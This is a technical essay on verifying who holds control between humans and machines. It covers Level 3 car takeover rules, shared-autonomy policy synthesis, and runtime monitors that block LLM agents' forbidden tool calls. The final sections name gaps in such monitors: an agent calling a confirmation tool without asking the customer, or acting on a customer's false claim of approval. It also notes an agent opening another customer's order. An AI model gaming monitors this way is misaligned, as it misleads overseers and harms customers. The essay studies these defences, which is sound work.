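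If a driver becomes unresponsive, the system may still treat them as available for up to 30 seconds after the last signs of availability. It must then warn the driver and, after 15 seconds of warning, issue a takeover request that lasts at least another 10 seconds. A driver who lost consciousness just after passing a check could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or nearly two kilometres at full speed, before the car began to stop. This is acceptable as long as the system can still drive safely, but it leaves little margin if something else goes wrong during that time.

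### Clauses that resist formalisation

Each formula treats "begin" and "off" as events that someone can identify, but for several clauses, identifying them is most of the difficulty. A steering input overrides the system if it exceeds a "reasonable threshold" of force and duration, which has to vary with the driver's attentiveness. The manufacturer chooses the thresholds and justifies them to a test organisation. An engineer can then prove that the software responds correctly to a given force and duration, but not that everyone who steers that way means to take over.

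Availability has the same problem. To judge a driver available, the system needs at least two signs, such as blinking or a conscious movement of the head, but a camera can't measure whether a movement is conscious. Attentiveness requires only one sign, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, which a driver can do while thinking about something else.

Another clause lets the system switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel "as a response to" the request. A temporal logic formula can express that the driver took hold of the wheel after the request, but not that the request caused it. A driver who accidentally grabs the wheel while reaching for a dropped phone, then glances up, would therefore satisfy the formula.

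The regulation's introduction also gives the driver more authority than its clauses do. It describes the driver as able "to override the system, at any time". Written as a formula, this would mean that the driver has a winning move in every state. But under the clauses, the system may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. In May 2026, the UK proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The new wording would still be too strong if it kept "at any time", because the system may delay deactivation.

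### What checks of vehicle software have covered

A Level 2 system can shut down after a fault, since the driver is supposed to be watching. A Level 3 system has to keep steering and braking until the driver responds or the car stops. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes a test of a design for doing this, in a project between the University of Stuttgart and BMW.

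The design has a primary control system and a backup. Arbitration logic chooses between normal operation and three fallback channels, depending on which control unit, connection or power supply has failed. Fritzsch and colleagues wanted to prove that the logic always chooses the right channel in time after any one or two failures.

Their model had about 1,500 lines of code and 69 state variables, and they wrote 38 properties in linear temporal logic. They distinguished 42 failures and checked each one alone. They also checked all 42 × 42 ordered pairs, because the order of two failures affects which channel should take over. This made 1,806 cases in total.

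An exhaustive search ran out of memory or took too long. One cause was the frequent use of "once", an operator that checks whether an event has ever occurred. Each use was replaced with a variable that becomes true when the event occurs and stays true. The same technique would simplify the rule that a machine may act only with an unrevoked grant, since one variable can record whether a grant is in force.

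They also limited the search to the first 70 steps of each run, and checking all 1,806 cases then took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores. They report no faults in the design. Many counterexamples appeared when they tried to let the control units run out of step with each other, but these came from unrealistic pauses in the model.

Each step represents 10 milliseconds, so 70 steps cover 0.7 seconds, including 0.15 seconds for startup. That may be long enough to check a switch between electronic channels, but a ten-second takeover request would need 1,000 steps. The result therefore supports the claim that some machine channel keeps control after a failure, but does not cover the handover to the driver. It also depends on all the control units updating at the same instant, which excludes the kind of message delay that produced two holders or none in the two-flag handover.

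In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (2019), Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden compared three methods on driving software still in development: model checking, proofs about program code, and supervisory control theory, which can calculate a controller from a model and a set of rules. They concluded that no single method was enough and that choosing the right level of detail was difficult.

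A later Chalmers paper, *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022), examined modelling errors that let a faulty controller pass verification. For example, if a model's assumptions about other traffic exclude every run in which the controller would fail, the proof succeeds without showing that the controller is safe. The researchers proved that certain conditions rule out two such errors. This is a more systematic defence than noticing that false properties are passing, as the software copilot team did.

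Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, developed a program logic for systems with fallbacks, including the simplex architecture. The logic combines assume-guarantee contracts with a construct for switching to another program when the first can't continue. They applied it to a car that has to pull over.

As in NASA's proof rule, the fallback has to work from every point at which it might take over. In Regulation 157, the first program corresponds to "keep driving during the request" and the fallback to "stop". Suppose sudden heavy rain prevents the sensors from detecting the lane. The regulation lists bad weather as a reason for a takeover request, not as a severe failure, so the system normally has to wait ten seconds before starting the stopping manoeuvre. It can slow down in the meantime, and it can brake hard if a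 collision is imminent. But the designer still has to show that the system can drive for ten seconds in conditions it has just identified as unsuitable. The safest way to do this is to issue the request while conditions are still tolerable.

### Steering during the handover

In a pure mode model, a handover takes one step, from a state in which the system is driving to one in which the driver is. Both states satisfy the rules about who holds control. But a real car keeps moving during the handover, and its path depends on the steering.

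A hybrid automaton can represent this. Like a state machine, it has a finite set of modes, but each mode also has equations for how quantities such as position and heading change over time. Conditions called guards determine when it may jump from one mode to another. Steering needs equations of motion, while the ten-second rule needs only a clock that starts with the request and a guard that permits the stopping mode once the clock reaches ten seconds.

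Take a car in a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres and 0.8 metres between its side and the edge of the lane. At speed v, staying in the bend requires a sideways acceleration of v²/1,000. If the system releases the steering, the wheels straighten and the driver does nothing, the car drifts from its path by half this acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. Releasing the steering gradually over three seconds slows the drift:

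| Speed | Time to reach the lane edge, sudden release | Time to reach the lane edge, gradual release |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 2.4 s | 3.7 s |
| 130 km/h | 1.1 s | 2.2 s |

All four cases look the same in the mode model, with the driver as the only holder of authority. The hybrid model shows that at 130 km/h a sudden release leaves the driver about a second. It also explains why the regulation requires the driver to be in control of the steering when the dedicated control switches the system off, and why it then allows a corrective function to reduce its steering support gradually. During a gradual release, the driver and the machine share the steering.

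This detail makes verification harder. No program can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a forbidden state. Tools instead calculate a region guaranteed to contain every reachable state, and the proof succeeds if that region avoids the lane edge. A region that is too large produces false alarms. The calculation also needs an assumption about how the driver steers.

### How long drivers take

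Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and drivers with another task were slower. Regulation 157 lets the car start to stop ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over, so the slowest drivers could still be preparing at that point. They could still take over during the stop, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Drivers who respond within ten seconds are not necessarily safer, because they may have grabbed the wheel before they understood the situation.

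In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over from automation. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Because a simulator poses no real danger, neither study gives reliable times for real motorways. But both studies show that drivers can accept control, which is the moment the formulas record, well before they are in full command of the car.

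A formal rule about acceptance therefore needs support from a hazard analysis, which looks for situations where a normally correct command is dangerous. One such analysis from 2025 listed 87 unsafe control actions for lane keeping. A control action is unsafe if giving, omitting or mistiming it leads to a hazard in a particular situation. Each unsafe control action is a candidate for a formula only if the model includes the situation that makes it unsafe.

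### The distracted driver

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone when heavy spray starts to hide the lane markings. The car issues a takeover request. Regulation 157 requires the car to suspend films and games on its own screens, but the car can't suspend the phone. After two seconds, the driver looks up and takes hold of the wheel. The system registers an attentive driver and switches off. The driver hasn't yet seen that the traffic ahead is braking, even though there was one holder of authority at every moment and the driver accepted control well within ten seconds.

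Whether this transfer was a good decision depends on the alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a crash is 10 in 10,000 if the driver takes over after two seconds and 1 in 10,000 after eight. If the car can slow down and stay in its lane for the extra six seconds with a crash risk of 2 in 10,000, the total risk of waiting is about 3 in 10,000. It would then be better for the car to keep control for those six seconds, even though the driver has already accepted control. If the car could barely sense the road and its risk during that time were 20 in 10,000, an immediate transfer would be better.

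Stopping has risks too, particularly in a live motorway lane. The regulation therefore requires cars that exceed 60 km/h to be able to change lanes while stopping, so that they can reach a hard shoulder if there is one. None of its handover clauses compares the risk of stopping with the risk of giving control to this particular driver. That comparison needs probabilities, which some later methods attach to estimates of the driver's attention.

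One reason not to let the car simply refuse a distracted driver's steering input is that the driver may have looked up because of something the sensors missed. If the car kept control of the steering at that moment, it would repeat the struggle at Nagoya. The regulation's variable threshold is a reasonable compromise, since it allows a designer to require a firmer or longer input from a driver who appears distracted. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a startled driver may also wrench the wheel hard enough to meet the threshold.

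### Where drivers can buy these cars

By late 2026, the two companies that pioneered Level 3 in Europe had left it out of their newest flagship models. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) that neither the new S-Class, launched in January 2026, nor the revised EQS offers it. The company's technology chief said Level 3 had limited practical use. Mercedes plans to skip it in favor of cars that need no driver as a fallback, which it doesn't expect to mass-produce until after 2030.

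BMW has dropped its Level 3 system from the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand but is still developing it, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). 凤凰网 reported in August that Stellantis had shelved a system it declared ready in February 2025 but never put on sale.

On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. It will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The security company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that, if a system relies on a person, the new rules require it to check that the person is ready before it transfers control, and to bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

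Meanwhile, carmakers are focusing on Level 2. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes plans to introduce hands-free driving at up to 85 mph on approved US highways in spring 2027. Its companion system for city streets still requires the driver to pay attention and take over whenever necessary. A Level 2 driver isn't guaranteed ten seconds to take over, and has to notice the problem while the car does most of the driving.

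## Choosing when control should switch under uncertainty about the human

In the distracted driver example, it was better for the car to keep control for another six seconds, but only because of the crash risks assumed for each choice. If engineers have such figures for every situation, they can use synthesis, in which a program computes the switching rule, instead of writing a rule and checking it.

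The usual model is a Markov decision process. Like a state machine, it has states and actions, but an action can lead to several next states, each with a given probability. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. If the actions include "the operator makes the next move" and "the machine makes the next move", the policy also determines who holds authority.

The requirements become probabilistic too. P≥0.95 (F done) means that the task eventually succeeds with probability at least 0.95. A probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of success under a given policy and the highest probability that any policy achieves. A runtime monitor can't detect a violation from one run, because a single failure is consistent with a 95% chance of success. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether the model's probabilities are right.

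### A robot arm and its operator

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, compute policies for robots that share control with a human operator, using three models. The first gives the probabilities of outcomes when the machine acts, the second gives them when the operator acts, and the third describes how the operator's attention changes when the machine asks for more or less of it. The operator can take over only in certain states of attention, and attention carries a penalty.

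In their main example, a robot arm puts a small and a large object into a box. The machine succeeds in 85% of attempts with the small object and 50% with the large one. The operator succeeds in 95% and 75%, respectively.

The machine can retry after a failure, so it will eventually put both objects in the box with probability 1, even if the operator never helps. A requirement with no deadline therefore gives no reason to involve the operator. Fu and Topcu reward speed by reducing the value of success by 2% for each step the task takes.

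A deadline has a similar effect. Suppose only the large object is left, and the operator is either attentive or distracted. Fu and Topcu don't let a distracted operator take over, but suppose here that one can, and succeeds in only 40% of attempts. The next attempt is then more likely to succeed with the operator in control if they are attentive (75% against the machine's 50%), and with the machine in control if they are distracted (50% against 40%).

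While the machine works, it can also ask for attention. Assume that a request makes a distracted operator attentive 75% of the time, and that an attentive operator stays attentive. (Fu and Topcu's own worked product uses 0.75 for this probability, but the result they print is correct only for 0.85.) The program works backwards from the last attempt:

| Attempts left | Best policy, operator attentive | Best policy, operator distracted | Machine alone |
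|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 84.4% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 87.5% |

For example, with two attempts left and a distracted operator, the machine makes the first attempt and succeeds with probability 0.5. If it fails, there is a 0.75 probability that the operator has become attentive, in which case the operator makes the last attempt. Otherwise, the machine does. The overall probability of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5), or 84.4%. With three attempts, the policy meets a 95% requirement whatever the operator's initial state, although the machine alone would not.

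A real system has to estimate whether the operator is attentive. If the probability of this is q, the operator's chance of success with the large object is 0.40 + 0.35q, which exceeds the machine's 50% when q is above 29%. For the small object, the threshold is 71% if a distracted operator succeeds 60% of the time. For a single attempt, an operator with a 50% chance of being attentive should therefore handle the large object but not the small one.

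### Trading success against effort

Fu and Topcu compute a set of policies, known as the Pareto set, rather than a single best one. Within this set, improving speed and reliability requires more human effort, and reducing human effort means losing speed or reliability. The user picks a policy by giving each goal a weight.

| Priority | Policy for the robot arm |
|---|---|
| fastest success | The machine asks for attention at once. The operator takes over as soon as they are attentive and handles both objects. |
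| least effort | The machine does everything and never asks for attention. |
| weights of 0.8 for success and 0.2 for effort | The operator handles the large object. If only the small one is left, the machine lets the operator's attention lapse and takes over if their attempt fails. |

The weights partly determine who holds authority, but they reflect a judgement about how much an operator's effort is worth, and no proof can show that this judgement is right.

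In a second example, a mobile robot crosses four types of ground. The operator steers better than the machine on sand (80% success against 65%), gravel and grass, but both succeed 95% of the time on pavement. The robot must visit one region and then another, or else keep returning to a third, while avoiding obstacles. The printed formula expresses obstacle avoidance as G F ¬unsafe, which requires only that the robot be outside the obstacles infinitely often. It should be G ¬unsafe, which requires the robot to stay outside them at all times. The mistake matters because synthesis looks for the best policy the formula allows, and this formula allows a route through an obstacle.

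### Alerts for an inattentive driver

Safe-SCAD, a project led by researchers at York, Virginia and Carnegie Mellon, applied synthesis to cars with automated lane keeping. Its controller chooses alerts and a speed that should keep the driver ready to take over, but it doesn't decide who drives.

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a system that classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. Eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch measure the driver's gaze, heart rate and sweating. A neural network uses these measurements and data about the car to predict whether the driver would respond to a takeover request, how soon, and how well they would then drive, with accuracies of 96%, 93% and 83% respectively. The system bases its classification on these predictions and the car's speed.

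The synthesised controller then chooses among eight combinations of two alerts and two speeds in each of 16 situations in which the driver isn't fully attentive, so there are 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. A genetic algorithm searches this set by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates so far. For each candidate it tries, a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected nuisance to the driver, progress with the journey, and risk over four hours of driving. The search took 98.58 seconds on a small desktop computer.

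The figures for each candidate are exact for the model, but the search only approximates the best set of trade-offs. The risk totals also depend on estimates, because the model checker adds up risk values that the designer supplies for each combination of attention and speed.

Calinescu and colleagues consider the network accurate enough because the car can stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. A wrong prediction may cause an unnecessary alert or stop, but it shouldn't make the car unsafe. Relying on the safe stop is sensible, although a driver whom the system wrongly classifies as attentive could still take over badly.

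Later work in the project addressed the network's errors. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* explains that engineers measure the network's uncertainty during development so that the synthesised controller can allow for it. While the car is driving, another check rates how reliable each prediction is, and the controller acts cautiously on doubtful ones. The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes the complete system as a proof of concept. In 2021, the team still planned to test it with people in a driving simulator.

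### Overriding alone and handing back by agreement

In August 2026, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, made the transfer of authority itself part of the model. At each step, the person and the machine each either act or do nothing, and the result depends on who has control:

| Who acts | Next holder if the person has control | Next holder if the machine has control |
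|---|---|---|
| nobody | person | machine |
| person only | person | person, with probability p |
| machine only | person | machine |
| both | machine | person |

The person can override the machine, but both must agree before control returns to the machine. The machine can't force a transfer in either direction. This protects the person's authority, but it rules out systems like Auto GCAS, which took control from an unconscious pilot.

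The policy minimises a cost that the person and the machine share. Acting costs the person h, for example in mental effort, and costs the machine a. Let D be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the person. Compared with doing nothing, an override by the person alone costs h − pD, and an agreed transfer costs h + a − D. The best choice is the one with the lowest cost. (When p is low, the paper's theorem and its plain-language summary give different boundaries, so the ones below come directly from these costs.)

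With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the values in the paper's test, and treating both costs as fixed, the rule while the machine has control is:

| p | Leave the machine in control | Person overrides alone | Both agree to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | D below 0.5 | never | D above 0.5 |
| 0.7 | D below 0.43 | D from 0.43 to 0.67 | D above 0.67 |
| 0.9 | D below 0.33 | D from 0.33 to 2 | D above 2 |

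An override by the person alone is worth considering only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. Below that, the machine should ask for a transfer rather than rely on the person to intervene. A person who has control should hand it back only if the loss would be lower with the machine in control by at least h + a, which is 0.5 here.

Banik and Hovakimyan describe p as the likelihood that the person uses their authority to override, but in the equations it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds. The same value of p could therefore describe a person who often fails to press a working button or one who always presses an unreliable button. Only the unreliable button violates the rule G (override → X H), so a designer would need to separate the two cases to verify that the person can take control.

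The test used a simulated drone descending to a set height. A mathematical controller that corrected errors quickly but used more effort played the part of the human. Banik and Hovakimyan set p by hand at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4, and gave the policy these values. They report average results over 1,000 runs:

| Strategy | Cost | Switches | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| computed policy | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
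| always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| always machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

In the paper's results, the computed policy saved 6% compared with the human alone and 11% compared with the machine alone, but the conclusion gives 35% and 47%. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the error-based rule's poor result to unnecessary switches, but that rule switched only half as often as the computed policy. The timing of its switches is a more likely cause, because the penalty for switching in this model is higher when the error is large.

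Each run lasted three seconds. Judging by the takeover times in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, few people could make nearly two switches in that time. The test shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold but provides no evidence about real operators.

### Where the human numbers come from

The pilot models in earlier sections describe what a person may believe or is supposed to do. The models in this section must also specify how often the person does it. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, found that such probabilistic models are rare in formal verification. Only one of the twelve entries in their comparison of formal models handles probabilities. Probabilistic models are more common in simulation, but they "generalize poorly with respect to the task and the context".

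Attention, workload and trust are hard to measure directly. Performance isn't a reliable measure of workload, because people often work harder when a task becomes more difficult and may do worse when they have too little to do. Workload measurements from separate tasks are also hard to combine, so researchers usually have to measure workload again when an operator does two tasks together. Fu and Topcu acknowledge a related weakness in their model, in which a tired or bored operator who takes over performs as well as an alert one.

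For Safe-SCAD, Calinescu and colleagues suggest taking figures from published studies, experiments with drivers, and recordings from cars in use. They found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive, one of the main quantities the controller needs. Models of the type they use also assume that the chance of a lapse doesn't depend on how long the driver has been attentive. In such a model, a driver in the third hour of a journey is no more likely to lose attention in the next minute than one who has just set off, unless the designer adds separate states for fatigue.

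Rare behaviour is particularly hard to measure. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, gives the example of a dangerous human action with a probability far below 0.001%, which might justify a cheaper safeguard. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below even 0.001% would take about 300,000 independent observations without any occurrence. Askarpour found that collecting enough data was a general problem for probabilistic human models, and that many results depended on the case study. Data from phones and GPS, for example, can show that a person crossed a room but not that they handed a tool to a robot.

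An average response rate can also hide differences between people. In the robot arm example, a request for attention works 75% of the time, and the policy has a 95.7% chance of succeeding within three attempts. If three-quarters of operators always respond and the rest never do, the average response rate is still 75%, but the overall success rate falls to 94.5%, below the requirement. For an operator who never responds, it is only 87.5%. Calinescu and colleagues propose controllers based on each driver's own data, which would help, but a new driver has no data yet.

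Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating p by counting how often the person overrides the machine when the machine has control and hasn't asked for a transfer. If the person overrides 12 times in 20 opportunities, the estimate is 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. Narrowing the interval to within 0.05 either way would take roughly 370 opportunities. The opportunities also include times when the person had no reason to override, so an operator who sensibly leaves a good machine alone would get a low estimate. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator when the estimate is low.

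### How errors change the rule

A small error in p can reverse the computed decision. If D is 0.48 in the August 2026 model, the rule leaves the machine in control when p is 0.60 but has the person override it when p is 0.65. The error does little harm because the two choices have almost the same expected cost near a threshold. In this example, the override lowers the expected cost by only 0.012.

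Larger errors in estimating p are more serious. Suppose D is 0.6 and the designer believes p is 0.9, but it is really 0.3. The rule then relies on the person to override alone. The average loss is 0.12 higher than from doing nothing, whereas an agreed transfer would have made it 0.1 lower. The machine never requests that transfer because the designer expected the person to intervene. A threshold for when an LLM agent should consult a person can fail in a similar way if the agent's estimate of its own reliability is wrong.

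The standard reply is that an engineer doesn't need exact figures, because sensitivity analysis shows how far each number can vary before the conclusion changes. In the robot arm example, the 95% guarantee holds as long as requests for attention work at least 65% of the time, which is much easier to test than the exact figure of 75%.

An interval model gives each uncertain probability a range and calculates the worst result. If requests work between 65% and 85% of the time, and an attentive operator succeeds in 70% to 80% of attempts, the policy succeeds with probability between 93.8% and 97.4%. The designer can then guarantee a success probability of at least 93%, but not 95%. As future work, Calinescu and colleagues listed a related technique for generating controllers that tolerate variations in driver behaviour.

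Intervals limit the harm from inaccurate estimates, but they don't correct a wrong model. Operators who never respond fall outside the 65% to 85% range, even though the average across all operators is 75%. Widening the range to include them would make the guarantee correct but much weaker. No range can account for a state the designer left out, such as an operator who looks attentive but has misunderstood the task.

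*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes recomputing the controller during operation, because Safe-SCAD's later method assumes that the network's training data represents real conditions. Recomputing could correct outdated figures, but in a system shared with a person it would also change the switching rule while the person was relying on the old one, which could cause mode confusion.

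A designer can keep the most important authority rules out of the calculation. For example, the designer could require every candidate policy to satisfy G (override → X H) and the override button to work whatever the estimate of p. A wrong estimate could then make the machine ask for help too late or too often, but it couldn't stop a person who pressed the button from taking control.

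## Enforcing rules of order on an LLM agent's tool calls

An LLM agent that issues refunds needs rules that hold even when the model misjudges a customer. Engineers can't guarantee this by verifying the model itself, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training and nobody can write a formula for everything a customer might type. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, calls static verification of whole systems that contain an LLM "currently impractical" and describes runtime verification as a complement.

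The LLM therefore takes the place of the untrusted controller in a simplex system. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) place the monitor where the model requests tool calls, because the irreversible harm they want to prevent happens there. Tool calls suit monitoring because each is a separate event that names a tool from a fixed list and has arguments of known types, such as an order number and a dollar amount. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues note in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that the monitor neither observes nor restricts the model's reasoning. The monitor also can't stop harm done in plain text, such as an agent telling a caller someone else's address.

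### One call through the loop

Most designs handle a call in roughly the same way:

1. The model proposes a call, such as a refund of $250 on a given order.
2. Software translates the proposal into an event and works out which of the rules' conditions it meets. For example, it is a refund, and the amount is above the limit.
3. The monitor calculates what its state would be if the call ran.
4. The software allows the call, blocks it, repairs it by proposing a compliant alternative, or holds it and asks a person.
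5. If the call runs, the software adds the result to the event. If not, the monitor returns to its earlier state.

The monitor has to do the trial calculation before the call runs. If it updated its state afterwards, it would report a forbidden refund only after the money had gone. Permission for a call also can't depend on that call's result. Xiao and colleagues' monitor can withhold a bad result from the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

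### A refund rule

Take the rule "no refund before the customer's identity is verified, and none above the limit without approval", with a limit of $100. With O for "once" (now or at an earlier step), the rule is:

G (refund → O verified) ∧ G ((refund ∧ amount > 100) → O approved)

The monitor needs to remember only two facts about the past, so it has four states:

| Monitor's state | Refund of up to $100 | Refund above $100 |
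|---|---|---|
| neither verified nor approved | block | block |
| verified only | allow | hold and ask a supervisor |
| approved only | block | block |
| verified and approved | allow | allow |

The two traces below differ only in their second step:

| Step | Accepted trace | Rejected trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The identity check succeeds. | The identity check succeeds. |
| 2 | A supervisor approves a refund of $250. | The customer writes that a supervisor has already agreed. |
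| 3 | The agent requests $250, and the refund runs. | The agent requests $250, and the monitor stops the call. |

The customer's message might persuade the model, but it isn't an approval event, so the monitor stays in the "verified only" state.

This formula has two gaps. One approval covers every later refund in the session, so a careful designer would tie each approval to an order and an amount, and make it valid for only one refund. The formula also allows three refunds of $90 without any approval. Preventing that requires a running total, which a monitor can keep as a counter.

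### Early rules and their limits

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced an early language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule is triggered by a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the family. Other responses stop the agent, run a substitute action, or have an LLM re-examine the plan. In the paper's tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay.

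AgentSpec has no operators for specifying the order of events. To allow a tool call only after an identity check, a programmer has to write the search through earlier calls by hand, as part of a condition.

### Agent-C's rule language

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, made order part of the language. Their system, Agent-C, has five basic statements, which a designer can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

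| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before | Every call of one kind comes after a matching call of another kind. |
| After | Every call of one kind has a matching call of another kind later on. |
| Seq | The trace contains two given calls in a given order. |
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition. |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool meets a condition. |

One rule for an online shop requires the agent to look up the customer by email before it reads an order. The lookup must succeed, and the order must exist and belong to the customer found. The trace may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C gets this from the shop's database through a read-only query.

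Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or some step. Leaving out the test that the order exists, this rule becomes:

∀t [order lookup at t → ∃t′ < t (email lookup at t′ ∧ customer found at t′ = owner of the order)]

In words, for every step t with an order lookup, there is an earlier step t′ whose email lookup returned the order's owner. The formula expresses "before" as a comparison of the two step numbers.

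To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, treats all steps so far as fixed, and lets later steps vary. The Z3 solver then determines whether any continuation satisfies the rules. If a rule requires another step before an order lookup, no continuation can satisfy it when the lookup is the agent's first call. Under an After rule that requires the agent to close any file it opens, a trace passes while a file is open because the agent can still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, the session ends in an error state.

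### Keeping a forbidden call from the tool

An LLM writes text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each according to a list of probabilities. Agent-C can access these probabilities in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Agent-C has the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time, and it deletes any argument of the wrong type. Once the call is complete, Agent-C runs the solver. If the solver finds that no continuation complies with the rules, Agent-C deletes the whole call and has the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. After a set number of failures, it issues a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

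Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities, so for their models Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it, and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. In both versions, the model may write a forbidden call, but Agent-C stops it before it reaches the tool.

Kamath and colleagues proved that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after any call this procedure returns. The proof is short because the procedure returns a proposed call only after the solver has found a compliant continuation. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the database between the check and the call. If someone cancelled the order after the check but before the refund, the monitor's result would be out of date.

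### Results on shop and airline tasks

The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an LLM plays a customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and Kamath and colleagues added 17 to each set in which the customer wants something forbidden. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, with an LLM judge called DynaGuard, and with no guard. The retail results include:

| Model | Guard | Followed the rules | Followed the rules and completed the task | Harmful outcome when the customer wanted something forbidden |
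|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

Agent-C also reached 100% on the airline tasks and with two smaller Qwen3 models. It usually raised task success as well, though AgentSpec did slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks (38.7% against 35.8%). Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit to an agent that completes a task while breaking a rule, so the unguarded agents may have finished more tasks than the table shows.

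In one test, an agent guarded by AgentSpec verified the customer correctly and then opened another customer's order. The calls came in the right sequence but concerned different customers. Agent-C blocked the order lookup because its rule links the customer found to the order's owner.

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a guard and 409 with AgentSpec. On airline tasks with the smallest model, Agent-C discarded an average of 23 tokens per step when it could delete and rewrite calls, and 498 when it had to prompt the model again. Task success was also higher with rewriting, at 39.3% compared with 36.7%.

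### What 100% conformance means

The 100% conformance figure means that the monitor found no violation of the written rules in any trace. The proof already guarantees this for every session that ends normally, so the tests mainly confirm that the program behaves as the proof requires. Kamath and colleagues count an outcome as harmful only if the agent also broke a rule, so the 0% harm rate follows from perfect conformance and isn't separate evidence.

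The monitor can miss violations. Some rules require the customer to confirm a change, and Agent-C treats this as done once the agent has called a tool named action_confirmed. The tool only adds a record to the trace, so an agent that called it without asking the customer would still score 100%. Similarly, the shop allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the printed formula accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Kekatos and colleagues conclude that temporal monitoring adds value when the trace exposes trustworthy history. An agent's own record that it has permission is weak evidence that the customer gave it.

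### Contracts for an agent and its surroundings

ContrAgent, a system published by Xiao and colleagues in September 2026, uses assume-guarantee contracts. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. When something goes wrong, the system reports whether the agent or its surroundings failed. In ordinary contract theory, a component no longer has to meet its guarantee once an assumption is broken. That would be dangerous for an agent with access to money, so the monitor also rejects events that permanently break an assumption.

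ContrAgent keeps the part of each formula that still matters and rewrites it after each event, instead of running a solver on every call. One example is the rule "no refund until the identity check", in the weak form that also allows sessions with no refund. An unrelated call leaves the formula unchanged, a successful identity check reduces it to "true", and a refund before the check reduces it to "false", which blocks the call. The work per call doesn't grow with the length of the trace, and it took 0.16 milliseconds in one test.

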